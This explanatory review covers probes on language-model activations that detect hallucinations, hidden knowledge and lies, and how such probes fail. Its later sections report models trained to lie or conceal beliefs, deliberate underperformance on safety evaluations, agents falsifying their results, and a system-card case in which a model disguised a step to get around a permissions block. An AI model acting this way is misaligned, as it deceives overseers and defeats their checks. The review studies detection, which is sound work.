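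A probe could still succeed just by detecting the word "story" in the prompt. To check for this, researchers could train it on some wordings and test it on others, including ambiguous ones such as "Tell me about Teodor Brankwell." They could roughly label the ambiguous prompts by asking the model afterwards whether Brankwell existed. They should also compare the probe with another language model that makes the same judgement from the transcript, to measure how much the activations add.

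Researchers could test what the model uses with an intervention, copying the activation from the end of a story request into a factual question about Brankwell that the model normally declines to answer. If the model then gave a birthplace, the copied activation would contain something that lets the model invent an answer.

### When the request doesn't settle it

When a prompt clearly asks for fiction, reading it is easier than examining the model's activations. They can add information only when the transcript leaves unclear whether a sentence is meant as fiction.

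A request for fiction can also call for facts. Suppose a user asks for a letter from Marie Curie to her sister about her first winter in Paris. The model should get the sister's name right but may invent the weather, and the user hasn't specified which other details should be real. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, describes a "gray zone" in which hallucinated content can be valuable for creative writing. A recall signal for each detail would be more useful here than one for the whole request, since a reader may want to know which parts of the letter the model recalled. That depends on whether recall looks the same in the model's activations inside fiction as outside it, which is the untested condition in the top row of the design.

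Role-play can also develop so gradually that it is unclear when the fiction began. In the chakras conversation, a monitor with a fixed truth probe would have rated the model's false claims as true just when a user might need a warning. The researchers later added a message telling the model it had been under evaluation and asking it to review the conversation. In the scripted reply, the model criticised its earlier answers, and the margin moved back towards the correct answers but didn't fully recover. The scores changed with the model's current role, which a reader could also identify from the text.

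An invented citation in a factual essay is a different problem, because the request is clear and the model departs from it in one place. Xu, Hu and colleagues classify a nonexistent paper as a fabricated entity and a made-up quotation from a real scientist as a fictional attribution. A signal for the kind of request would presumably indicate "factual" throughout the essay and miss both. A detector would have to look at the citation itself. That case may resemble Claude's wrong answer about Andrej Karpathy, in that the model recognizes the author's name but retrieves no paper. To check whether a cited paper exists, though, searching for its title would usually be quicker and more reliable than using a probe.

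## Do models know answers that they do not give?

When a model answers a question with the wrong city, its activations may still contain signs that the answer is wrong, or even that another city is right. Azaria and Mitchell made an early version of this claim in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). "Lying" in their title covers any false statement, even one made without intent to deceive.

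They collected simple statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They made most of the false ones by swapping in a random wrong value, so that "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 1" became "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". They trained a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from the activation at the last token, using five topics for training and the sixth for testing. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* and got nearly the same figures. With activations from the middle layer of Llama 2 7B, the network's average accuracy was 83% in both studies. Giving a model a few labelled examples and asking it whether a statement was true gave about 54%, barely better than guessing.

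But people had written most of these sentences, and some of the falsehoods were very easy to spot, such as one about zebras that fly. Finding signs of a model's own mistakes requires answers that the model wrote. Azaria and Mitchell tested the probe on a small set of 245 sentences written by OPT-6.7B, an older open model from Meta. Its best average accuracy was 64%, or 71% with a tuned cut-off.

### Reading the right token

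In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answer questions freely and found that how well a probe tells right answers from wrong ones depends heavily on which token it reads. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", for example, "Hartford" is the word that makes the answer right or wrong. On TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, a linear probe on Mistral's chat version had an AUROC of 0.71 at the last token of the response and 0.85 at the last token of the answer itself. The best score based on the model's outputs, the lowest raw score among the answer's tokens, reached 0.75. For Llama's chat version the gap was smaller, with 0.83 for the probe and 0.79 for the output-based score.

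Much of this success has little to do with the particular answer. A probe on the last token of the question, before Mistral had written anything, already reached an AUROC of 0.76. At that point a probe can only detect whether the model tends to get that kind of question wrong. An AUROC across different questions therefore doesn't show that the activations distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

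Orgad and colleagues tested this more directly by drawing 30 answers to each question and using the probe to pick the best. The probe hardly helped on questions the model already got mostly right. It helped most where the model showed no preference for the right answer, such as when right and wrong answers came up about equally often, or when the model kept repeating one mistake but gave the right answer at least once. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some of these groups. These gains are easy to overrate, because sorting questions into the groups requires already having the right answers.

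### Scoring every candidate answer

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the idea into a definition. They treat knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a question q, take every possible pair of a right answer a and a plausible wrong answer b. For a scoring method S,

K = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, b)) / (number of all pairs)

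If K is 1, the method ranks every right answer above every wrong one. The full definition averages K over all rewordings of the question, but the experiment used a single wording to save computation.

An external scoring method uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal one can also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method has a higher average K on those facts than every external method, by a margin large enough to rule out chance.

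The researchers tried three external methods of scoring a candidate answer. The first used the probability that the model would generate the answer, and the second adjusted that probability for the answer's length. For the third, called P(True), they showed the model the question and the candidate answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and took the probability of the word "True". The internal method was a linear probe on the model's activation after it had processed the question and the candidate answer.

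One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Google's Gemma 2 9B scored the candidates like this:

| Candidate | Probability of printing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
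| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight right-wrong pairs, and only the probe ranks all eight correctly. K depends only on this order, not on the size of the scores. Some of the probe's margins are small, with "Volvo" scoring 0.080 and "BMW Group" 0.065. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe would have rejected every candidate, including both right answers.

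The full experiment covered about 1,700 questions on four relations: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a performer's record label and a book's author. For each question, Gemma, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B each produced 1,000 sampled answers and one greedy answer, and another language model judged which were right. The probe had a higher average K than the best external method in all 12 combinations of model and relation. On average, its K was 40% higher (for example, about 0.7 rather than 0.5). The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

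P(True) was always the best external method, and it is the main reason for Llama's small gap. So we can get some of the knowledge missing from a model's answers by showing it a candidate answer and asking whether it is correct. A better prompt might reveal more. The definition requires an internal method to beat every external one, but the experiment could only try a few, so "hidden" here means hidden from the external methods tried.

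### Right answers that never appear

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers added the right answer from their dataset to the list of candidates. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked this answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it. The share was 7.2% when they counted only answers that the model had less than a 1% chance of printing. In the Volvo example, Gemma never printed "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, though it sometimes printed "Volvo".

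Using a model's activations to choose its answers produced only a small practical gain. Averaged over the three models, greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly. Choosing the most probable sampled answer gave 22.3%, and using the probe to choose among the sampled answers gave 23.7%. When the researchers made sure that the right answer was among the options, the probe chose correctly 32.0% of the time. Someone who doesn't know the right answer can't add it to the options, so most of that improvement is unavailable in practice.

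The comparison also favours the probe because Gekhman and colleagues trained it on labelled answers but used the external scores as they were. Each training pair consisted of a right answer from greedy decoding and a wrong one sampled at a setting that makes unusual words more likely. A probe could therefore tell them apart by learning what a typical answer looks like. That can't fully explain its results, because it often prefers answers that the model would almost never print. The researchers also kept the facts in the test out of the training data, so the probe couldn't memorise them.

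### Cheaper signs of a wrong answer

Someone who only wants to flag wrong answers has alternatives to a probe. The simplest is to check the model's output probabilities, but these can be low merely because there are several ways to word the same answer. Semantic entropy, a method that Kuhn, Farquhar and others introduced in 2023 and 2024, deals with this by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning, and calculating the entropy over the groups instead of the wordings.

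Suppose we ask a model ten times where the Empire State Building is, and it answers "New York" four times, "NYC" three times, "New York City" twice and "Boston" once. The entropy is 1.85 bits if we count these as four different answers, but 0.47 bits if we group them by meaning, which better reflects how settled the model's answer is. The method needs many samples and a way to compare them, and it misses mistakes the model makes every time, such as the associated hallucination that Obama was born in Chicago.

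An even easier method is to ask the model how sure it is. Gekhman and colleagues asked for scores from 0 to 1, 1 to 10 and 1 to 100, and all did poorly. They note that such scores have mainly proved useful for reasoning tasks. P(True), which uses the probability the model assigns to a verdict instead of a number it states, does better but usually trails a probe. In Orgad and colleagues' TriviaQA test, its best AUROC was 0.74 for Mistral and 0.73 for Llama, compared with 0.85 and 0.83 for the probe.

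Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, compared several signals on the same answers. They asked models for long, detailed answers and had Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, check each name, date and citation. A linear probe then scored every token, and the highest score within a name or date became the score for the whole of it. They also trained a stronger version, a LoRA probe, which makes small changes to the model's own weights as well. These are the AUROCs for two Llama models, one with 8 billion parameters and the other with 70 billion:

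| Signal | Long answers, 8B | Long answers, 70B | Quiz answers, 8B | Quiz answers, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improbability of the printed tokens | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Entropy of the next token | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| LoRA probe | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

For the small model's quiz answers, plain entropy did slightly better than the linear probe, so someone with access to output probabilities would have had little reason to read the activations unless they were willing to train the LoRA version. The probes had a much larger lead on long answers, probably because a model writing several paragraphs has many choices of wording at each point, which makes uncertainty about the next word a poor guide to uncertainty about a fact. The linear probe did about as well on medical questions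 from a dataset it hadn't been trained on (0.86 and 0.87), whereas no uncertainty measure exceeded 0.67.

Some of the probes' lead here also comes from supervision, since they were trained on about 25,000 labelled responses and the uncertainty measures used no labels. The labels are noisy. When Obeso and colleagues planted errors in Wikipedia passages, their labelling system found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the details that were still correct. Probes trained on one model lost only about 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC when tested on answers written by another model, so much of what they detect may not be specific to the model that wrote the text.

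These scores are still too low for unsupervised use. The linear probe caught 59% of the invented entities in the 8B model's long answers and 65% in the 70B model's, with a cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. The researchers also built a system that stops and declines to answer when a probe's score gets too high. It had to give up about half of the correct answers to reduce false ones meaningfully.

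### What does a truth probe detect?

Levinstein and Herrmann argue in *Still no lie detector for language models* (2025) that a truth probe may have learned something merely correlated with truth. For example, if every true statement in the training set is also widely believed, a high score could indicate either truth or wide belief, and more data of the same sort won't show which. They consider it an open empirical question whether models have beliefs, and doubt that these probes can answer it.

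They also showed that Azaria and Mitchell's kind of probe fails on negated versions of its training statements. A truth probe that gives "Paris is in France" a high score should give "Paris is not in France" a low one. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, reply that the trained probe is at fault. They trained new probes on negated statements, and these separated true from false about as well as before. This suggests that the activations still carry the information, but it is little help to someone who is already using a probe and can't retrain it for each new phrasing.

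Haller and colleagues' own results give less support to the idea that activations reveal more than text. They changed the form of statements but kept the meaning, by adding typos or stray punctuation, using odd word order, or translating them into French or Spanish. They again trained a new probe on each version, so a drop in performance can't be explained by the probe's unfamiliarity with the wording. They measured how unusual a statement was for a model by its perplexity, which is 20 if the model gave the tokens an average probability (geometric mean) of one in 20.

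In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements, and it fell as perplexity rose. On a set of exam questions, it fell about as fast for questions the model answered correctly as for the whole set. The size of the effect varied greatly between models. The researchers measured a slope of −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model tested, and only −0.07 for Gemma 3 4B. Translating the statements lowered the scores even though it did not raise perplexity.

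Haller and colleagues acknowledge that some of these changes, such as punctuation noise, are unlikely in ordinary use. In Llama 3.1 8B, P(True) deteriorated faster than the probes, with a slope of −0.64 compared with about −0.45. The result is therefore evidence against a stable internal record of what is true, but not a reason to prefer the model's own verdicts.

Probes also transfer poorly between tasks. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of ten datasets, including quiz questions, mathematics and film reviews, and tested it on the other nine. Most scores were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence of a general signal for truth, because the researchers counted a probe that ranked answers in reverse as a success. Even so, the probes rarely did better on a new task than the output probabilities. Transfer was best between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

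Training on a wider range of data may help with this, as it did for Ying and colleagues. Obeso and colleagues trained a linear probe only on invented entities and quiz answers. When used to detect wrong solutions to mathematics problems, it had an AUROC of 0.86 in the 70B model, compared with 0.79 for semantic entropy. In the 8B model, both scored about 0.85.

### Harder tests with the model's own answers

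Servedio and colleagues suspected that probes had scored well partly because their test statements were artificial. They first replaced the random falsehoods with falsehoods to which the model assigned almost as high a probability as the truth. The probe's accuracy in Llama 2 7B fell fairly modestly, from 83% to 74%, or to 77% if they also trained it on the new statements.

They then asked Llama 2 7B and OPT-6.7B each quiz question ten times and kept only questions where about half of the answers were right. The probe's average accuracy on these answers was between 55% and 60%, whichever layer it read, and tuning the cut-off didn't help much. Recognising hard questions made Orgad and colleagues' probe useful before Mistral had begun to answer, but it doesn't help here because each question has about as many right answers as wrong ones.

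The best reply is that the probe read the wrong token. Servedio and colleagues followed Azaria and Mitchell in using the last token, and when Orgad and colleagues did the same, their probe's AUROC on TriviaQA dropped from 0.85 to 0.71. Gekhman and colleagues' probe also had to separate right from wrong answers to the same question, and it did so better than the output probabilities in three newer models. They had trained it on pairs of answers to the same question, which may be what such a test requires. This explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it by running that probe on Servedio and colleagues' answers.

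### Correct, or judged correct by the model?

A model that gives a right answer will usually say it is right when asked. A probe trained to detect correct answers might therefore detect the model's judgement instead of correctness. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separates the two by looking at cases where they conflict.

Lu had each of four chat models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, answer a large set of mathematics problems and questions about film actors eight times. For each question, Lu kept one right and one wrong answer and asked the model about each, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" Lu used the question only if the probability of "Yes" was at most 0.3 or at least 0.7 for each answer. The important comparison is between right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. A probe for correctness should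 score the rejected right answers higher, and a probe for the model's judgement should score the endorsed wrong answers higher.

A probe trained on correctness can end up following the model's judgement instead. Suppose correctness moves an activation by +1 or −1 along one direction, and the model's judgement moves it by +2 or −2 along a perpendicular direction. Most training examples are either correct and endorsed, at (1, 2), or wrong and rejected, at (−1, −2). The difference between these two groups points along (1, 2), so the probe's score is the first coordinate plus twice the second. A correct answer that the model rejects, at (1, −2), therefore scores −3, while a wrong answer that it endorses, at (−1, 2), scores +3.

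The models behaved as in this example. Lu built a direction using only correctness labels from one subject and applied it to the other. In all eight tests, the direction tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.87.

Lu then estimated one direction for judgement and another for correctness. The judgement direction was the average difference between endorsed and rejected answers, calculated separately for right and wrong answers. The correctness direction was the average difference between right and wrong answers, calculated separately for endorsed and rejected answers. The judgement direction carried over between mathematics and films in every test, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction scored between 0.17 and 0.44, worse than guessing. The difference between the two directions remained after Lu adjusted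 for the answers' probability and length, and two standard multiple-choice tests gave a similar pattern.

This is the most serious objection to reading a correctness probe as a measure of truth, though it has limits. Lu examined only confident disagreements and doesn't estimate how common they are. Where judgement and correctness agree, a probe that follows judgement will still flag wrong answers. The directions are differences between averages, so a probe fitted to a particular task might do better. Sorting judgements into yes and no may also have left some judgement in the correctness direction. If the model endorses right answers with probability 0.95 and wrong ones with 0.8, both count as yes, but the correctness direction will still include the difference in how strongly the model endorses them.

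Gekhman and colleagues' result is a partial reply, because their probe ranked answers better than P(True), which uses almost the same question as Lu. The probe must therefore detect something the model's verdict leaves out. That could be information about the truth or the same judgement with less noise, since the wording of a prompt can affect a verdict. Running the probe on Lu's conflicting cases would help show which.

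### When can we say that the model knows?

In the Volvo example, the evidence supports only a narrow claim about what information Gemma's activations make available to a linear classifier. A classifier trained on other questions can use these activations to rank two right answers above four wrong ones, although Gemma would print "BMW" about three times in four.

We would need more evidence to say that Gemma knows who made the B58. The ranking should stay the same when the question is reworded, and the model should get related facts right, such as that the B58 is a bus. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that they tested neither. Given Lu's results, the ranking should also hold in cases where the model rejects the right answer when asked about it. Showing that the model has the answer but fails to use it would require an intervention, because a probe can't show what a model uses.

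Even then, the knowledge would be limited to recognising an answer. The probe identified "Volvo Buses" only after the researchers had put it on the list, much as a student may pick the right option in a multiple-choice test but be unable to fill in a blank. The researchers found answers that three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters could recognise but almost never produce, using four kinds of short factual question.

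A low score for a single answer shows even less. It means the activations resemble those behind wrong answers in the probe's training data. Gekhman and colleagues point out that detecting a wrong answer doesn't require knowing the right one. For example, a probe might correctly flag "Leeds" as a wrong answer when the model is asked where Teodor Brankwell was born, but he never existed, so there is no right answer for the model to know.

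## Can activations tell a lie from a mistake?

Suppose a model writes "Marie Curie was born in Paris." It may have no better answer stored, or it may have "Warsaw" stored and still get the question wrong. It may be playing a character who believes this, or it may be lying. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses a common definition of lying, which is making a false statement while believing it to be false. In measurable terms, a model lies when it states one thing while other evidence shows that it represents the opposite. This definition doesn't require an intent to mislead, although the everyday meaning of lying usually does.

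Researchers disagree about which contexts the other evidence may come from. Some count a false statement as a lie if the model has shown in any other context that it has the right answer. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute require that the model represent the statement as false in the same context in which it makes the statement. The choice matters because models often contradict themselves without any sign of dishonesty.

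### Errors despite knowledge

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each quiz question six times. If all six answers were right, they counted the fact as known, and if none was right, they attributed the error to ignorance. They excluded questions with one to five right answers.

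They then asked the known questions again with different prompts. One prompt requested factual and precise answers, another described a weak student taking a hard test, and a third began with three wrong answers to other questions. The models got between 4% and 24% of the known questions wrong. The wrong examples caused the most errors, but even with the request for factual answers, the models got 4% to 12% wrong. With that request, Mistral 7B changed its answer for the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific.

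This answer could count as a lie under the looser definition, since Mistral had named the right ocean six times. But those six answers don't show what the model represented when it printed "Pacific".

Simhi and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activation at the last token of the answer to sort answers into correct ones, errors made from ignorance and errors made despite knowing the answer. The classifiers were right 60% to 70% of the time when the prompt contained wrong examples and about 50% of the time otherwise, compared with 33% for guessing. The activations therefore carry a weak sign of the difference. Rerunning the model with an added instruction to be factual, whatever the problems in the text, also helps tell the two kinds of error apart. It corrected 9% to 51% of the errors made despite knowing the answer, depending on the model and prompt, but at most 3% of the errors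 made from ignorance.

### Training a probe on instructions to deceive

A truth probe is poorly suited to finding lies, because a lie and an honest mistake are both false. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and others trained a probe on instructions instead. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes and builds on this method.

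The researchers tell a model either "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" or the same sentence with "deceptive" in place of "honest". After either instruction, they insert the same reply, such as a true sentence about the blue whale. They discard the reply's last five tokens, which leaves "The blue whale is the" and removes the word that makes the sentence true or false. They then train a linear probe on the remaining activations to predict which instruction the model received. Since the reply is the same in both cases, the probe has to use whatever the instruction changed in the activations.

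The researchers score a new reply by averaging the probe's output over the reply's tokens. They choose a cut-off that flags only 1% of ordinary replies. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduces the probe at layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B and sets the cut-off using 1,000 ordinary replies.

The tests involved more elaborate deception than the training did. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes one in which the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip against company policy, its boss asks whether it had inside information. In another test, the model deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. Natarajan and colleagues report that the original probe had AUROCs above 0.96 in such tests.

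Goldowsky-Dill and others also reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the published code set the cut-off using individual token scores pooled across all the ordinary replies, although the probe classifies each reply by its average score. With the cut-off corrected, the share of deceptive replies caught in a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. The original cut-off must have been too low and flagged more than 1% of ordinary replies.

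*AgentDecept* (2026) shows that a probe with a high AUROC can still make a poor alarm. It tests probes on the records of tool-using AI agents, some of which falsified their results. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.979 for falsification. It caught 56.8% of the falsified runs when the cut-off allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it allowed 1%. Even a 2% rate is high for a long run, because a run with 20 neutral turns would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm if they occurred independently.

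The agents in this test were Gemini models, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, while that model processed the agents' transcripts. The probe therefore had no access to any information in Gemini's activations that was missing from the text. A strong reader of the same transcripts might have found the falsifications too.

### Different kinds of lie

Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection by Kretschmar and others, varies both what a model lies about and why. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) used four of its sets to test probes trained on other examples of deception. The table shows AUROCs for a linear probe two thirds of the way through the layers of Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. The last column is for a probe trained and tested on the same kind of lie.

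| What the model lies about | Trained on other deception | Trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, such as whether it is human, when told to convince the user | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| The user's gender, which its training made it keep secret | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The two columns differ in more than the training data. For the last column, the researchers asked the model whether its reply had been deceptive, filled in "No" as its answer, and read the activations at that answer. But a probe trained on other deception did no better with this follow-up question, scoring between 0.12 and 0.55.

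An AUROC of 0.13 means the probe gave the truthful reply a higher deception score than the lie in 87% of pairs. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents a direct fabrication in the opposite way to a false denial of hazardous knowledge. A simpler possibility is that the probe partly responds to bad behaviour in general, since in this set the lie is a harmless-looking denial and the truthful reply is an admission of dangerous knowledge. Reversing the probe's scores would correct the results for this set but ruin them for lies about being human, so an observer would have to know in advance which kind of lie to expect.

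The high scores in the last column suggest that the activations usually differ between the two groups. They are weaker evidence that the activations contain a signal for lying, because a probe trained on a single set can use any difference between its groups, including the wording of a denial.

Natarajan and colleagues tried to find a better general probe by changing the instructions used in training. They wrote 57 pairs of instructions, some about particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, exaggeration or hiding information, and tested the resulting probes in Gemma 2 9B on ten sets of replies. The original instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.69. The best single replacement gave 0.72, and choosing the best specialised probe separately for each set gave 0.80. The last figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each probe using the same replies they scored it on.

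The original probe did worst on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. On MASK's questions about well-known facts, the probe's AUROC was 0.37. A probe trained on instructions about dishonesty under pressure reached 0.70.

### What else the probe may detect

In the training data, "deceptive" only means that the model was told to pretend to be deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues argue that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of what the model says. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of factual statements only 2.5%. This is good evidence that the subject of the statements matters little. But a probe that detected only the instruction to pretend would show the same pattern, and it would miss lies that the model tells without such an instruction.

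Natarajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which these probes also flagged stories and harmless role-play, and suggest that the probes may partly separate factual from creative writing. The instruction itself begins with "Pretend", though in both versions. A probe could also react to deception as a topic. To check, researchers could run it on an honest summary of a fraud trial, which would describe lies without the model telling any.

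### Can a reader of the text do better?

Cooney and colleagues compared this kind of probe with a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, that read the model's answer and any reasoning before it. They asked over 30 open models quiz questions that each model could answer correctly under a neutral prompt, and used varied system prompts to make the models answer honestly or lie. The judge didn't see these prompts. The scores are balanced accuracies, which average the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies labeled honest, so guessing gives 0.5.

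For most models, the judge did better than the probe, with scores of 0.74 to 0.99. The probe did better on Llama 3.3 70B, where it scored 0.84 and the judge 0.53, and on three older Gemma models, where it scored 0.74 to 0.81 and the judge 0.52 to 0.60. These four models write no separate reasoning before they answer, so the judge often had little more than a wrong answer to a quiz question, which looks the same whether the model lied or made a mistake.

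Here the activations seem to reveal something that the visible text leaves out. But a reader who saw the system prompt would often have seen the instruction to lie, and the judge's strict confidence cut-off of 8 out of 10 may have made it miss some lies. The test also contains few honest mistakes, because the researchers kept only questions that the model could answer, so a detector that flagged every false answer would do well. A harder test would include, among the honest replies, the kind of errors Simhi and colleagues studied, in which a model gets a question wrong despite knowing the answer. The detector would then have to tell lies from mistakes on questions the model can answer.

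The researchers also trained 13 models to hide something. One was trained to treat every user as a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it used the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". When a user asked whether it thought they were male or female, it denied having any information. In its reasoning, it wrote that it knew the answer and should deny it.

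On these models, the probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.52, compared with 0.85 on the quiz questions. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the problem was that the cut-off set on ordinary replies didn't suit these models. The judge scored 0.82, but it could read the written reasoning, and the researchers had kept only training examples in which that reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

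A second probe did better, with a median score of 0.65 on the 13 models. The researchers asked the model "did you lie in the last message?" and read the activation at its "yes" or "no". They had trained the probe on models told to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then stick to the lie, so it couldn't rely on the answer alone. When they used a prompt instead of training to make a model keep the user's gender secret, this probe scored 0.85, while the first still scored about 0.5. The first probe therefore fails on this kind of lie whether the model is trained or prompted to tell it, while the second seems to lose accuracy because of the model's training.

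*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports training newer probes that are highly effective in Cooney and colleagues' setting, so the earlier low scores may be due more to the particular probes than to a lack of information in the activations. Training can also change a model so that probes give wrong results, and Cooney and colleagues did not test their detectors against such training.

### Checking that a lie was a lie

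All these scores depend on the labels. If a probe flags a reply that the researchers labelled honest, either the probe or the label could be wrong, and only independent evidence of what the model believed could show which. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers currently lack examples they can label with enough confidence.

Some apparent lies may be learned associations. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may have learned to connect the name with wrong answers without representing those answers as false. Other apparent lies may be role-play. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a secret service agent whose president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also included stage directions, such as a description of the agent's rigid posture, which suggests that it was writing fiction.

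A prompt may also change what a model represents as true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a rival model. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. After MASK prompts, however, it almost always identified itself as Gemini when asked to stop role-playing. If the Qwen prompt changed Gemini's representation of its own identity, "I am Qwen" was a mistake rather than a lie, and a good lie detector should not flag it. The claims to be human in the table above may also be mistakes for the same reason.

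The labels can also contain errors. Cooney and colleagues used a model that doesn't refuse hazardous questions to check the hazardous multiple-choice answers that Liars' Bench had collected from Llama 3.3 70B. The checking model's answer differed from the supposedly correct one in 34% of the cases labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. The checking model makes mistakes too, but some of these "lies" are probably right answers. Similar errors in Mistral's data could explain why even a probe trained on that kind of lie reached only 0.82.

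Asking the model what it believes isn't a reliable check either. Llama 3.3 70B, with no special training, said it had a hidden objective. When Cooney and colleagues asked it about four hidden behaviours it had never been trained to show, it said it had them 17.5% to 20% of the time.

A model's written reasoning can provide better evidence, as it did for the 13 trained models, but it limits what a test can cover. Smith and colleagues note that if researchers label lies only from the reasoning, every lie that a model doesn't write about counts as honest. Cooney and colleagues describe a more general circularity, in which researchers already need some way of detecting a lie to show that the model believes the opposite of what it says. Their tests can therefore include only lies that some method can detect. This makes it hardest to include the lies for which activations would be most useful,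 those that nothing else reveals.

### Concealment in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic has used activations to look for concealment in its own models. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, documents earlier versions that took reckless or deceptive actions to complete their tasks, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The newsletter kenhuangus describes one case in which the model tried to get around a permissions block by disguising the step that raised its permissions. Features associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active during such episodes, even where the written reasoning gave no explicit sign of either. TechRadar also reports that these signals didn't always appear in the model's responses.

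According to the newsletter, Anthropic cautioned that the most severe incidents came from earlier training versions and that it had seen no clear cases of this kind in the final model. The features' names are only interpretations, and a feature named "concealment" might also be active when a model reads about security or thinks about how someone else could hide something. Its activity would be stronger evidence that the model was hiding something if it were rare in similar tasks where the model hid nothing. A careful reader of the full record could have found the attempt to get around the block from the model's actions alone, but the features added evidence about how the model represented what it was doing.

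In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes still takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. This would help to tell a deliberate violation from an accident, but a model can represent an action as forbidden without lying about it. Showing that it lied would also require a false statement, such as a report to the user that it had followed all the rules, and evidence that the model represented the statement as false when it wrote it.

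## What do models represent without writing it down?

Two tools from 2026 turn activations into words more directly than probes or features do. The Jacobian lens produces a ranked list of words, and a natural language autoencoder produces a short description. Anthropic researchers have used both, mostly on the company's Claude models.

The tools have found many things that the models' text leaves out, usually for reasons that have little to do with lying. Sometimes the user asked for a short answer without working, or the model is preparing something, such as a rhyme, that it will write later. Training also sometimes shapes how the model replies, including what it never mentions.

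### Words that an activation makes more likely

The logit lens turns a middle-layer activation into word scores by multiplying it by U, the table of weights that the model normally applies to its last activation. It often gives poor results in earlier layers because a model doesn't represent a concept the same way at every depth. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for these differences. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) built the J-lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by measuring how a small change to an activation at layer ℓ and token t affects the last layer's activation at that token and at every later one.

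A table of numbers called a Jacobian records these effects. If raising one number in the middle-layer activation by 0.01 raises a certain number in the last activation by 0.03, the entry for that pair is 3. The researchers averaged the tables over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_last,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, over all prompts and all positions with t′ ≥ t

To read an activation, they multiply it by the averaged table and then apply the model's usual final steps, where "norm" is a rescaling:

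word scores = softmax(U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

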